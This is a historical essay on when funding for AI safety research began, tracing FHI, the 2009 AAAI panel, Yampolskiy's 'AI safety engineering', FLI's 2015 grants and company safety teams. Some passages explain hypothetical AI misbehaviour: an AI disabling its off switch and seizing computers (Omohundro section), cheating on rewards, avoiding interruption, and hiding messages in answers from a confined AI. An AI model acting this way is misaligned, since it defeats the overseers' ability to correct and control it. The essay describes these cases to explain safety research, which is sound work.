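FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after its host faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. An FHI website set up after the closure points to Sandberg's history, the technical reports and old copies of the official site at the Internet Archive. These sources help to date the research but are much less useful for working out how budgets were divided. Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased.

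The worst gap in FHI's published records, from 2011 to 2015, predates its closure. FHI published achievement or annual reports for much of 2005 to 2010 but apparently none for the next five years, when AI became a main line of work. A historian can work out roughly what FHI spent on AI in the earlier period, when the amount was close to zero, but has to estimate the substantial later spending from staff lists. The accounts of the university or the Philosophy Faculty might provide the actual figures if someone with access to them separated out FHI's grants.

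### 2005 or a later date

The case for 2005 is that FHI was the first university institute with paid staff whose subject included human extinction, and AI was one of the dangers that most worried them. FHI also made the topic more respectable. The 2008 conference put Yudkowsky on a programme with academics who studied other catastrophes, which would have been unlikely at a Singularity Institute event. For the academic study of existential risk, 2005 is a fairly clear starting date.

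The institute's founding in 2005 is a weak date for the start of spending on AI safety. None of its first posts was for AI, its founding gift was for "big-picture questions", and its largest early project was about improving human minds. The remaining argument for 2005 is that Bostrom probably spent some of his paid time thinking about superintelligence, but the same was true of his British Academy fellowship, so that argument would put the start in 2003.

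The date moves to 2009 or 2010 if the research had to be mainly about AI risk, since Bostrom was then writing his AI chapter and Armstrong his report, and to 2011 if the post had to be created for that purpose. The best date for the first dedicated academic spending on AI safety in the narrow sense is 2011. The salary can be dated to that year, although its amount is unknown. This was seven years after the Singularity Institute asked its donors to pay Yudkowsky to do the same kind of work.

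## Professional recognition and the name "AI safety", 2008 to 2011

The Singularity Institute and FHI could pay people to work on AI risk, but they could not make it a field without recognition from other researchers. That recognition may have begun with two events around 2010. The main American association of AI researchers held a study of AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009. Then Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a new field he called "AI safety engineering".

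### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He said in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AI researchers would sooner or later have to make some sort of assessment, because people outside the field were talking so much about intelligent machines.

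AAAI lists 25 panel members. Three of them, Oren Etzioni, Diana Spears (formerly Gordon) and Milind Tambe, had worked on making software agents safe. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI was on the panel.

After months of discussion by email and phone, members met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The New York Times gives the date as 25 February, but AAAI organised the meeting and is the better source. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had halted some experiments and needed to act quickly, whereas many AI researchers found progress in AI disappointingly slow.

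The panel had three subgroups:

- David McAllester's subgroup examined the pace of AI progress, the idea of an intelligence explosion and the possible loss of human control.
- Tambe's subgroup was originally about disruptive advances, but seems to have become the one on shorter-term challenges. It considered privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminals' use of AI in computer viruses.
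- David Waltz's subgroup dealt with ethics and law, including who is liable when a machine makes a costly decision that nobody foresaw.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. McAllester himself was less sure, and later told a correspondent that people should not dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades.

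The panel doubted the main fear behind AI safety in the narrow sense, but still recommended some of the research that people with that fear wanted. Members agreed that better ways of understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would help reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and study how likely one was.

These conclusions come from an interim report, which was reprinted in a book as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012). The final report had not appeared by then, and AAAI's page on the panel still lists none. In a reply printed with the 2012 version, Itamar Arel warned that dismissing human-level AI could be a historic mistake.

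### What the panel cost and what followed

AAAI probably paid for the meeting, since it commissioned the study, but neither AAAI nor the chairs say who paid or how much. AAAI's photograph of the meeting shows 19 people. If travel and lodging cost $2,000 per person, the total would have been $38,000, or about 6% of what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010. The money would also have paid for discussion rather than research, so the panel is weak evidence under both the payment and activity criteria.

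No research grants can be traced to the panel's recommendations. It presented its work at IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference, that July. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the panel's clearest successor, a Stanford University programme that was to produce a report on AI and society every five years. Stanford accepted Horvitz's proposal for it in June 2014. Horvitz suggested 18 topics. One was safety and autonomy, and another was loss of control. He expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing some of the concerns raised about AI. Counting the programme's whole budget as AI safety spending, even in the broad sense, would therefore be a mistake.

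The panel also doesn't seem to have persuaded many researchers that the problem was urgent. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk from about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but not immediate action. By the time of the talk, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this to faster progress, especially in machine perception, which was finally starting to work.

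The panel shows that prominent AI researchers were willing to discuss I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and formal versions of Asimov's laws in the same study. But agreeing that some questions deserve study is much weaker than recognising a field, and the panel left out the organisations that worked on those questions full time.

### Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives"

Steve Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008. According to Timelines Wiki, he argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. The reasoning is that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources.

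Take an invented example. An AI has the job of sorting a company's archive, and has a 90% chance of finishing if nobody interferes. There is a 20% chance that the managers will switch it off first. Its chance of finishing is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If the AI disables the switch, its chance of finishing the job rises to 0.9. If taking over the company's other computers would raise that to 0.95, it has a reason to do that too. An AI that chooses whatever makes finishing the job most likely has these reasons even if it doesn't fear being switched off or want power for its own sake.

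That condition is also the part of the argument most open to challenge. An AI that obeyed a dont-disturb constraint on the switch, like those in Weld and Etzioni's planner, would leave the switch alone. Still, the argument shows that a harmless goal doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour. Bostrom later built on it in his thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same means.

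The paper is AI safety research in the narrow sense, and it influenced later work. But nobody has established who, if anyone, paid Omohundro to write it. It belongs in a history of the field's ideas, but it can't yet be used to date the start of spending.

### Yampolskiy's proposal

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) claim in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that Yampolskiy coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as its short form, and presented his ideas at a conference in 2011. (The co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke.) They accept that somebody may have used the phrase informally before, but as far as they know, Yampolskiy was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication, and they credit him with making it popular.

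The conference paper was published as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013). It is partly an attack on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. Yampolskiy objected that people disagree about ethics, so no moral code would satisfy everyone, and that a machine as moral as a human would sometimes behave immorally. He wanted computer scientists to make machines "inherently safe and law abiding" instead.

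One of his methods was to confine a superintelligent AI and ask it only "safe questions", which people could have answered without its help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer. Each would take three years to develop and test, and they seem equally likely to work. If the scientist tries the wrong one first, the cure arrives three years late. Assuming that exactly one of them works, choosing at random causes an average delay of

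½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 years.

A correct answer from the AI would remove that delay. Yampolskiy considered the question safe because the scientist might have made either choice anyway, and because a one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message. Repeated use weakens this protection, since ten one-bit answers could carry any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, messages.

Yampolskiy's "grand challenge" for the new field was to design safety mechanisms that still work after an AI has redesigned itself thousands of times. Ideally, each version would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check. This is close to the self-approval problem that the Singularity Institute had already been studying. Yampolskiy also called for review boards to assess AI research. Projects that might lead to uncontrolled general AI would face funding limits or a ban, possibly with an exception for work on safety measures.

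Yampolskiy didn't name a funder in the paper, so no payment for the work is known apart from his university salary.

The paper is more useful for the recognition criterion. Yampolskiy cited Gordon's work from 1998 to 2004 as concrete research that had already begun, and discussed it alongside Drexler's and Bostrom's ideas about confining an AI. He also suggested that advocacy by groups like the Singularity Institute might have helped bring the subject into mainstream publications. Gordon's research and the institute's had developed separately, but Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, treated both as part of one subject. This was his own view, however, and he was still asking colleagues to start the first specialised journals and conferences.

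At least one of those groups soon adopted his name for the field. Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute co-wrote another paper with Yampolskiy, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposed a science of safety engineering "based on maximizing for what humans value". This was closer to Friendly AI than Yampolskiy's original proposal.

### Earlier uses of the words

At least one person used the term "AI safety" seven years before Yampolskiy says he coined it. In 2003, Bill Hibbard, whose book *Super-Intelligent Machines* came out in 2002, criticised the Singularity Institute's plans for Friendly AI on mailing lists. Schoon (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes him as writing that "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety is the AI's values". Hibbard used the phrase in passing, without defining it, so he probably expected readers to understand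 it. He thought the institute was wrong to concentrate on controlling an AI's thoughts. According to *SIAI critique*, his page about the dispute, the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation for safe AI.

This doesn't contradict Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, who allowed for earlier informal use. They mention M. Rodd's 1995 journal article, "Safe AI—is this possible?", which combines the same two ideas in a slightly different form. Fox and Das published a book on safe medical AI in 2000.

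| Term | Early use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 1987 | Article by Mitchell Waldrop in *AI Magazine* |
| Safe AI | 1995 | Title of Rodd's article |
| Friendly AI | By 2001 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* |
| AI safety | 2003 | Hibbard's message, quoted by Schoon |
| AI safety engineering | 2010, by Yampolskiy's account | Conference paper of 2011 |
| AI alignment | 2015 | "Corrigibility" |

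Yampolskiy may have been the first to use "AI safety" in a peer-reviewed publication, though he wasn't the first to use the phrase. No earlier peer-reviewed example is known, but a search of old conference papers could still find one.

If the claim is about founding a research programme, it is wrong, because Weld and Etzioni, Gordon, and the Singularity Institute had all started years earlier.

Yampolskiy probably also doesn't deserve most of the credit for making the name popular. In the essay *Alignment and safety part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute recalls that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, hoping to make their work more respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The director associates this approach with the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".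 This is one person's memory, and MIRI was already using the phrase when it interviewed Yampolskiy about his paper. Still, it suggests that the name spread widely only several years after his talk, and for reasons that had little to do with him.

The term "AI alignment" came later. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky credit "Corrigibility", a paper on AI systems that don't resist correction by the people in charge of them, with introducing it. Both co-wrote the paper, so they know its history well but aren't neutral judges of who came first. The term usually refers to making an AI's goals match what people intend, which is only part of AI safety. Safety also includes ways to limit harm even if an AI's goals are wrong, such as confining it and asking it safe questions.

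### Names and dates of spending

A shared name makes it easier to find related work, set up a grant programme for it and add up the results. But a name can come long after the first payment. A search for "AI safety" would probably miss both the Singularity Institute's 2004 appeal and the public grants behind Weld and Etzioni's paper, because the people involved used other terms. Searching for "AI alignment" would make the start look even later.

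An early name doesn't settle when the field began either. Machine ethics had a name by 1987 and an AAAI symposium in 2005, three years before the AAAI panel began. If machine ethics is part of AI safety in the broad sense, researchers had recognised at least that part of the field by 2005. Yampolskiy would have objected to including machine ethics, since he proposed safety engineering as an alternative and complained that most machine ethics papers were purely philosophical.

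Some of the later rise in spending under the name "AI safety" may reflect a broader use of the term rather than new work. Once it included preventing car crashes, a funder could apply it to engineering work that it had been supporting for years.

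## The first grant competition and the first company budgets, 2014 to 2017

By 2014 MIRI and FHI were both paying people to work on AI safety, but computer scientists elsewhere had no dedicated fund to apply to. FLI opened one in January 2015 with money from Elon Musk. AI companies began to pay safety researchers at about the same time.

### From *Superintelligence* to a $10 million pledge

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that people might get only one chance to give a superintelligent machine the right goals, because a machine with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction. AI Impacts dates the field's rapid growth from the book's publication. There is some evidence that funders read it. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a background report for Open Philanthropy, uses Bostrom's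 paperclip factory example. Nobody can tell how much less these funders would have given without the book.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for all of it. FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 5% of it on conferences, so the meeting cost at most about $145,000, none of which counts as research spending under the activity criterion.

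The conference produced an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a list of research priorities. More than 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of the year, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that well-known researchers accepted AI safety in the broad sense as a subject. It is weaker evidence that they accepted it in the narrow sense, since a person could want AI systems to do what people intend without expecting any of them to become superintelligent. For the same reason, it doesn't prove that researchers had become less sceptical about an intelligence explosion than the AAAI panel had been six years earlier.

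Musk then pledged $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015), FLI's announcement of the awards, attributes his decision to the letter and quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI had an interest in presenting its letter as the cause, and Musk had been worried about AI before he saw it.

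### The call for proposals

The money took most of a year to get from Musk's pledge to the researchers.

| Date in 2015 | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | FLI announces Musk's pledge | $10 million |
| 22 January | FLI calls for proposals | About $6 million |
| 1 July | FLI names 37 winning teams | About $7 million |
| August | Open Philanthropy awards its contribution | $1,186,000 |
| 1 September | Grant period begins and first payments are due | First instalments |

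Most of these dates come from *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016). A historian could easily misdate the payments. On 1 July, Fortune (2015) reported that 37 groups had "received" a share of the money, two months before FLI planned to pay anyone.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial and excluded work on making it more capable. Eligible subjects included proving that a program meets its specification, keeping people in control of a running system, liability law, autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on jobs. FLI gave priority to research that would still help if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", but it also accepted work on present-day problems that might be a first step towards such research. The competition therefore covered AI safety in the broad sense but favoured work that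 fit the narrow sense.

FLI also meant to pay for work that other funders would not, and thought a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA or a company. Weld and Etzioni's grants had come from the kind of public funder that FLI expected to turn this research down.

Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a research centre), a short budget and a CV. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them. FLI counted 16 reviewers in all.

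About 300 researchers or groups applied, requesting $105 million in total. Roughly one in eight won, and the awards came to about 6% of the money requested. The number of applications is a poor measure of the field's size, because an initial application took little effort and the rules didn't require earlier work on the subject. But it does show that many academics were willing to describe their research as AI safety to get funding.

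FLI recommended the grants to a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the recipients. Someone checking the payment criterion may therefore need the foundation's tax return as well as FLI's.

### What the awards paid for

FLI has given the total as $7 million, $7.1 million and, in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in its annual report add up to $6,704,830. The $7.1 million is close to the sum of Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, so it may be the money available rather than the recommended awards.

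| Type of award | Number | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | $342,727 |
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | $180,000 |
| All | 37 | $6,704,830 | $1,500,000 |

About 93% of the money was for research, a far higher share than at the Singularity Institute in 2011. Bostrom received the award for a centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge group on AI strategy and policy.

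The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes his plan to extend inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. In Russell's version, the machine and the person cooperate, and the machine must account for the limits of both its own reasoning and the person's.

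Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 for a related problem, which is that people often fail to do what they want. Suppose a woman stays in bed instead of going swimming, and a program starts with even odds on whether she would rather swim or sleep. If it assumes that people always choose what they most want, it concludes that she would rather sleep. Now suppose it allows a 60% chance that someone who would rather swim stays in bed anyway, compared with 90% for someone who would rather sleep. The probability that she would rather swim is then

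(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4.

The program now treats her preference as uncertain, and it can ask her or watch for longer before it acts.

FLI also funded competing approaches to the problem of self-modifying AI. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to build simplified models of powerful AI systems and work out mathematical foundations for making them safe. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 for a project that rejected the usual reliance on proofs. He argued that proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions and run into Löb's theorem. His systems would make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep only those that experience supported. Two groups that disagreed about methods were working on the same problem with money from the same competition, which counts as evidence under the recognition criterion.

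In 2015, Daniel Weld won a $200,000 grant to study planning programs that can't tell good side effects from bad ones. His 1994 paper with Etzioni had described much the same problem, with deleted files and a blocked highway as examples, but this time the funder called the work AI safety.

Several awards count as AI safety spending only in the broad sense. Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318 to study the economic transition to AI, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a one-day meeting on AI and jobs. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 for research on human control of autonomous weapons. A historian using the narrow sense should leave out at least the work on jobs.

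Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the approximate minimum FLI had stated. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that her $49,310 grant, together with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little for workshops and a website.

### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Open Philanthropy named risks from AI as a priority in March 2015, and it followed the competition closely in case good proposals went without funding. After reading the first applications, it told FLI around May that it would probably add at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the final panel meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The grant record, Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, dates the award to August.

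Open Philanthropy also wanted to get around a restriction on Musk's money, which FLI had to spread evenly over three years at $2 million a year. If all the projects started together and a quarter of the first year's $2 million went to one-year projects, FLI would spend only $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million of the $6 million unused. With a second source of money, the panel could choose short projects without this loss.

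In its April 2017 "Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute", Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding cut-off before it decided to contribute. Some might still have been funded if FLI had made other grants smaller. After a year, six of the eight projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

Open Philanthropy had a favourable but mixed opinion of the competition as a whole. It thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Another eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. Many of the three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

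GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that Open Philanthropy's staff had friends, former colleagues and housemates among the applicants and organisers. These ties make its criticisms more persuasive than its praise. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers might describe a project as AI safety and then do what they would have done without the grant.

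One paper that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed as a result of its grants is hard to classify. In 2016 Russell and Aijun Bai published a way to speed up a planning method by treating similar situations as one. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes this as letting artificial agents look further ahead. Better planning could help an agent avoid accidents, but it also makes the agent more capable, and FLI's rules had excluded research aimed at making AI more capable. A historian who applied the activity criterion paper by paper would count less than the full $6.7 million.

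### Evidence of a shared field

If the field began when it was recognized as one, 2015 is a much stronger candidate for its start than 2000 or 2005. Researchers from different disciplines competed for the same money, and other experts judged their work as contributions to one subject. Open Philanthropy called the competition the field's first formal request for proposals and the first set of grants that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety. The winners included the presidents of two major AI associations, Thomas Dietterich of AAAI and Francesca Rossi of IJCAI.

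Public funders also showed some interest. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's letter, and Russell argued that one of the foundation's calls for proposals should include language like FLI's. Open Philanthropy thought a DARPA programme on explaining AI decisions might also be partly a result of the competition, though it had no specific evidence of this.

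But about $2.0 million, or 30% of the total, went to groups and researchers already in the field: Bostrom's centre, MIRI (for two projects), Seth Baum (for a project on superintelligence) and the Center for Applied Rationality. The competition connected them to university researchers who had rarely, if ever, worked with them. That is a good reason to date the wider research field to 2015, but spending began earlier, since several of the recipients had been paying for safety research for years.

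The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that by the end of 2016 its grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The workshop count is a poor measure of spending because it includes events that grantees only attended. FLI reported that its grants funded 15 workshops.

### Farquhar's estimate

Sebastian Farquhar made the estimate that AI Impacts published in February 2017, and first posted it on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. FLI funded the project behind it. Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. For those that also did other work, he estimated the share that went to AI safety. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

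| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics and outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | Not set |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

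A chart published with the estimate gives the 2017 forecast as $10.5 million. Most of the difference from the table is $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which Farquhar included only in the charts. About $0.4 million remains unexplained. He called the 2017 figures "a very loose guess", so the gap matters less than it would in a record of actual spending.

Farquhar counted zero academic technical work in 2014 because of the rules he used. He left out verification and control work that people did for other reasons, which excluded most of the relevant research in computer science departments. He also put FHI under strategy, although he acknowledged that it did a limited amount of technical work. The academic technical row therefore omits the salary of Stuart Armstrong, who had held a technical safety post at FHI since 2011.

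All but about $0.05 million of the $1.22 million in that row for 2016 came from FLI's grants. Weld's research on safe planning in the 1990s, for example, falls outside the estimate, but 37% of his FLI grant, or $74,000, counts for 2016. Some recipients were starting new work and others may have been renaming work they were already doing, but the row doesn't distinguish between them.

The totals also depend on Farquhar's spending schedule for FLI's grantees (nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016). FLI's annual reports list its payments, which give a third way to date the same grants.

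| Method of dating the grants | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When FLI awarded them | $6.7 million | $0 |
| When FLI paid the recipients | About $2.6 million | About $2.2 million |
| When recipients spent them, if Farquhar is right | $0 | About $2.5 million |

The payments are the shares of FLI's spending that it reported for AI research, 89% in 2015 and 84% in 2016. Farquhar's method is the best for measuring research activity, but its figure of zero for 2015 is probably too low. Grace's grant ran for one year from September 2015, so if she spent it evenly, a third of it, about $16,400, went on work in 2015. Farquhar made one exception, including about $0.13 million for Bostrom's new centre in the strategy row for 2015.

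The FLI grants account for almost none of the increase in spending from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015. MIRI and the companies each added $0.70 million, and strategy work added the remaining $0.13 million. In Farquhar's series, 2015 is an important year for company spending, though most histories single it out because of the FLI grants.

### Safety researchers at AI companies

DeepMind started in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its founders signed FLI's open letter, and some had worried about AI's risks for years. But DeepMind's main business was building AI, and Farquhar counted no safety spending there until 2015. Dating company spending from 2010 would repeat the mistake of counting the Singularity Institute's whole budget from 2000.

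Farquhar's company figures rest on his rough rate of $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, which includes overheads and computing. His figure of $0.45 million for OpenAI in 2016, for example, corresponds to

1.5 researchers × $300,000 = $450,000.

| Company | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | $0.40 million | $1.00 million | $1.50 million |
| Google Brain | $0.15 million | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
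| OpenAI | $0.15 million | $0.45 million | $0.45 million |

The DeepMind figure for 2016 looks too high. Farquhar thought DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of the year, most of whom had only just arrived. If one researcher worked all year and three others only in December, the total is 1.25 years of work. At $300,000 a year, that would cost $375,000, less than half what he entered. His figure is closer to the yearly cost of the team DeepMind had by December than to what it spent during the year.

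The OpenAI figure of $150,000 for 2015 is also odd, because the organisation was founded only that December. That amount would pay for half a researcher for a year, or six researchers for December alone.

Researchers moving to companies could also raise total spending without adding any research. Farquhar estimated that a researcher who left a poorly paid non-profit job for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much, even if they did the same work. Several researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and FLI, so some of the growth in the industry row came from researchers changing employers.

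Some research drew on both company money and grants. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published "Safely Interruptible Agents", which FLI listed as a result of Bostrom's grant. It concerns machines that learn by trial and error and that people sometimes need to stop. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for taking the road and 6 for crossing a yard, but an operator stops it on half of its trips by road, and it then gets nothing. The road is now worth an average of

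½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The robot learns to use the yard, where nobody stops it. With Armstrong and Orseau's method, the robot disregards the interruptions when it learns, so it still values the road at 10 and has no reason to avoid the operator. The paper builds on Armstrong's 2010 report on shutting down an AI. FLI's grant and DeepMind's payroll each covered part of its cost, so a dataset that recorded only grants would miss DeepMind's share.

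### "Concrete Problems" and the Berkeley centre

Many scholars date technical work on AI safety from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which six researchers published in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google, John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. They used a cleaning robot to explain five problems:

- The robot may cause harmful side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across a room.
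- It may cheat on its measure of success. A robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess could simply close its eyes.
- People may be unable to check its work often enough to tell it when it has done something wrong.
- It may try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It may behave badly in a place that differs from where it trained. Habits learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

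None of these problems was entirely new. Weld and Etzioni had studied side effects, and Yudkowsky had described "wireheading", a form of cheating on a measure of success. But the paper presented them as questions about the machine learning systems that companies were then building, and proposed experiments researchers could run. MIRI's research at the time put little emphasis on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that was behind most recent progress in AI. Open Philanthropy thought deep learning was also under-represented among the winners of FLI's competition, perhaps because FLI had encouraged small budgets and some strong applicants had withdrawn.

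The year 2016 is therefore a reasonable date for the start of a shared research agenda on safety in modern machine learning. Technical research on AI safety in general began earlier. MIRI had been doing it steadily since 2013, and FLI's grant period began nine months before the paper came out. The paper is also hard to use for dating spending, because much of its cost was part of company salaries and nobody has published the amount.

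In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which continued his work on machines that learn what people want. It gave academic safety research a lasting base in a major computer science department, whereas FLI's grants had mostly paid for projects of up to three years. Farquhar entered only $0.05 million for the centre in 2016 and forecast $0.50 million for 2017. He expected new centres to spend their money slowly if they had trouble hiring. As with FHI, the centre's opening date is weak evidence of when most of the spending took place.

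### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), this was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

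Open Philanthropy classed the grant as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, but the money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. OpenAI later cited robotics and the computer game Dota as examples of its work in its first two years. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger, unrestricted grant.

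In return, Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 and now ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member were to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the grant would fund. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than a group that only studied the risks. Hoffman argued that the grant mainly gave OpenAI a public endorsement of its claim to be a safety project. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

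Farquhar made his 2017 forecast before the announcement. The table shows how his $9.09 million total changes if other amounts replace the $0.45 million he entered for OpenAI.

| What counts as OpenAI's safety spending | Amount | Total for 2017 | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $8.64 million | 0% |
| Estimated cost of its safety researchers | $0.45 million | $9.09 million | 5% |
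| One year of the grant | $10 million | $18.64 million | 54% |
| The whole grant in the year of the award | $30 million | $38.64 million | 78% |

The right figure depends on what the total is for. Someone studying Open Philanthropy's priorities should include the full $30 million, since Open Philanthropy gave it to reduce the risks of AI. The estimated cost of the safety researchers is a much closer measure of spending on research, though it is rough and leaves out any work on policy.

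## How histories and datasets choose a starting date, and what the choice changes

A historian can defend dating the start of spending on AI safety research to either a 1994 planning paper or a 2015 grant competition. Most published accounts use a date between the two, often without giving a reason. The choice greatly affects growth rates and claims about who paid first, but has very little effect on the field's total spending to date.

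### The candidates side by side

In the table, "in part" means that the case only partly meets a criterion or that a fact needed to decide is missing.

| Date | Who paid | Amount | Work paid for | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1994 | National Science Foundation, Office of Naval Research, University of Washington | Not established | Planning programs that avoid harm | Scope (broad), activity; payment in part |
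| 1990s | A British research council | Not established | Safe medical decision programs | Scope (broad), purpose; activity and payment in part |
| 2000 | US Naval Research Laboratory | Not established | Safety checks for agents that learn | Scope (broad), activity; payment in part |
| 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Under $100,000 | Founding the Singularity Institute | Scope (narrow) and purpose in part |
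| 2001 | Probably the Atkinses | Not established | *Creating Friendly AI* | Scope (narrow), activity; purpose in part |
| 2004 | Singularity Institute | Not established; appeal sought $20,000 | Theory of Friendly AI | Scope (narrow), purpose, activity, payment |
| 2005 | Oxford's James Martin School | £203,665 budget in the first year | FHI, mostly on human enhancement | Activity, payment |
| 2009 | Probably AAAI | Not established | Expert panel on AI's future | Scope (broad); recognition in part |
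| 2011 | University of Oxford | Not established | First technical safety post at FHI | Scope (narrow), purpose, activity; payment in part |
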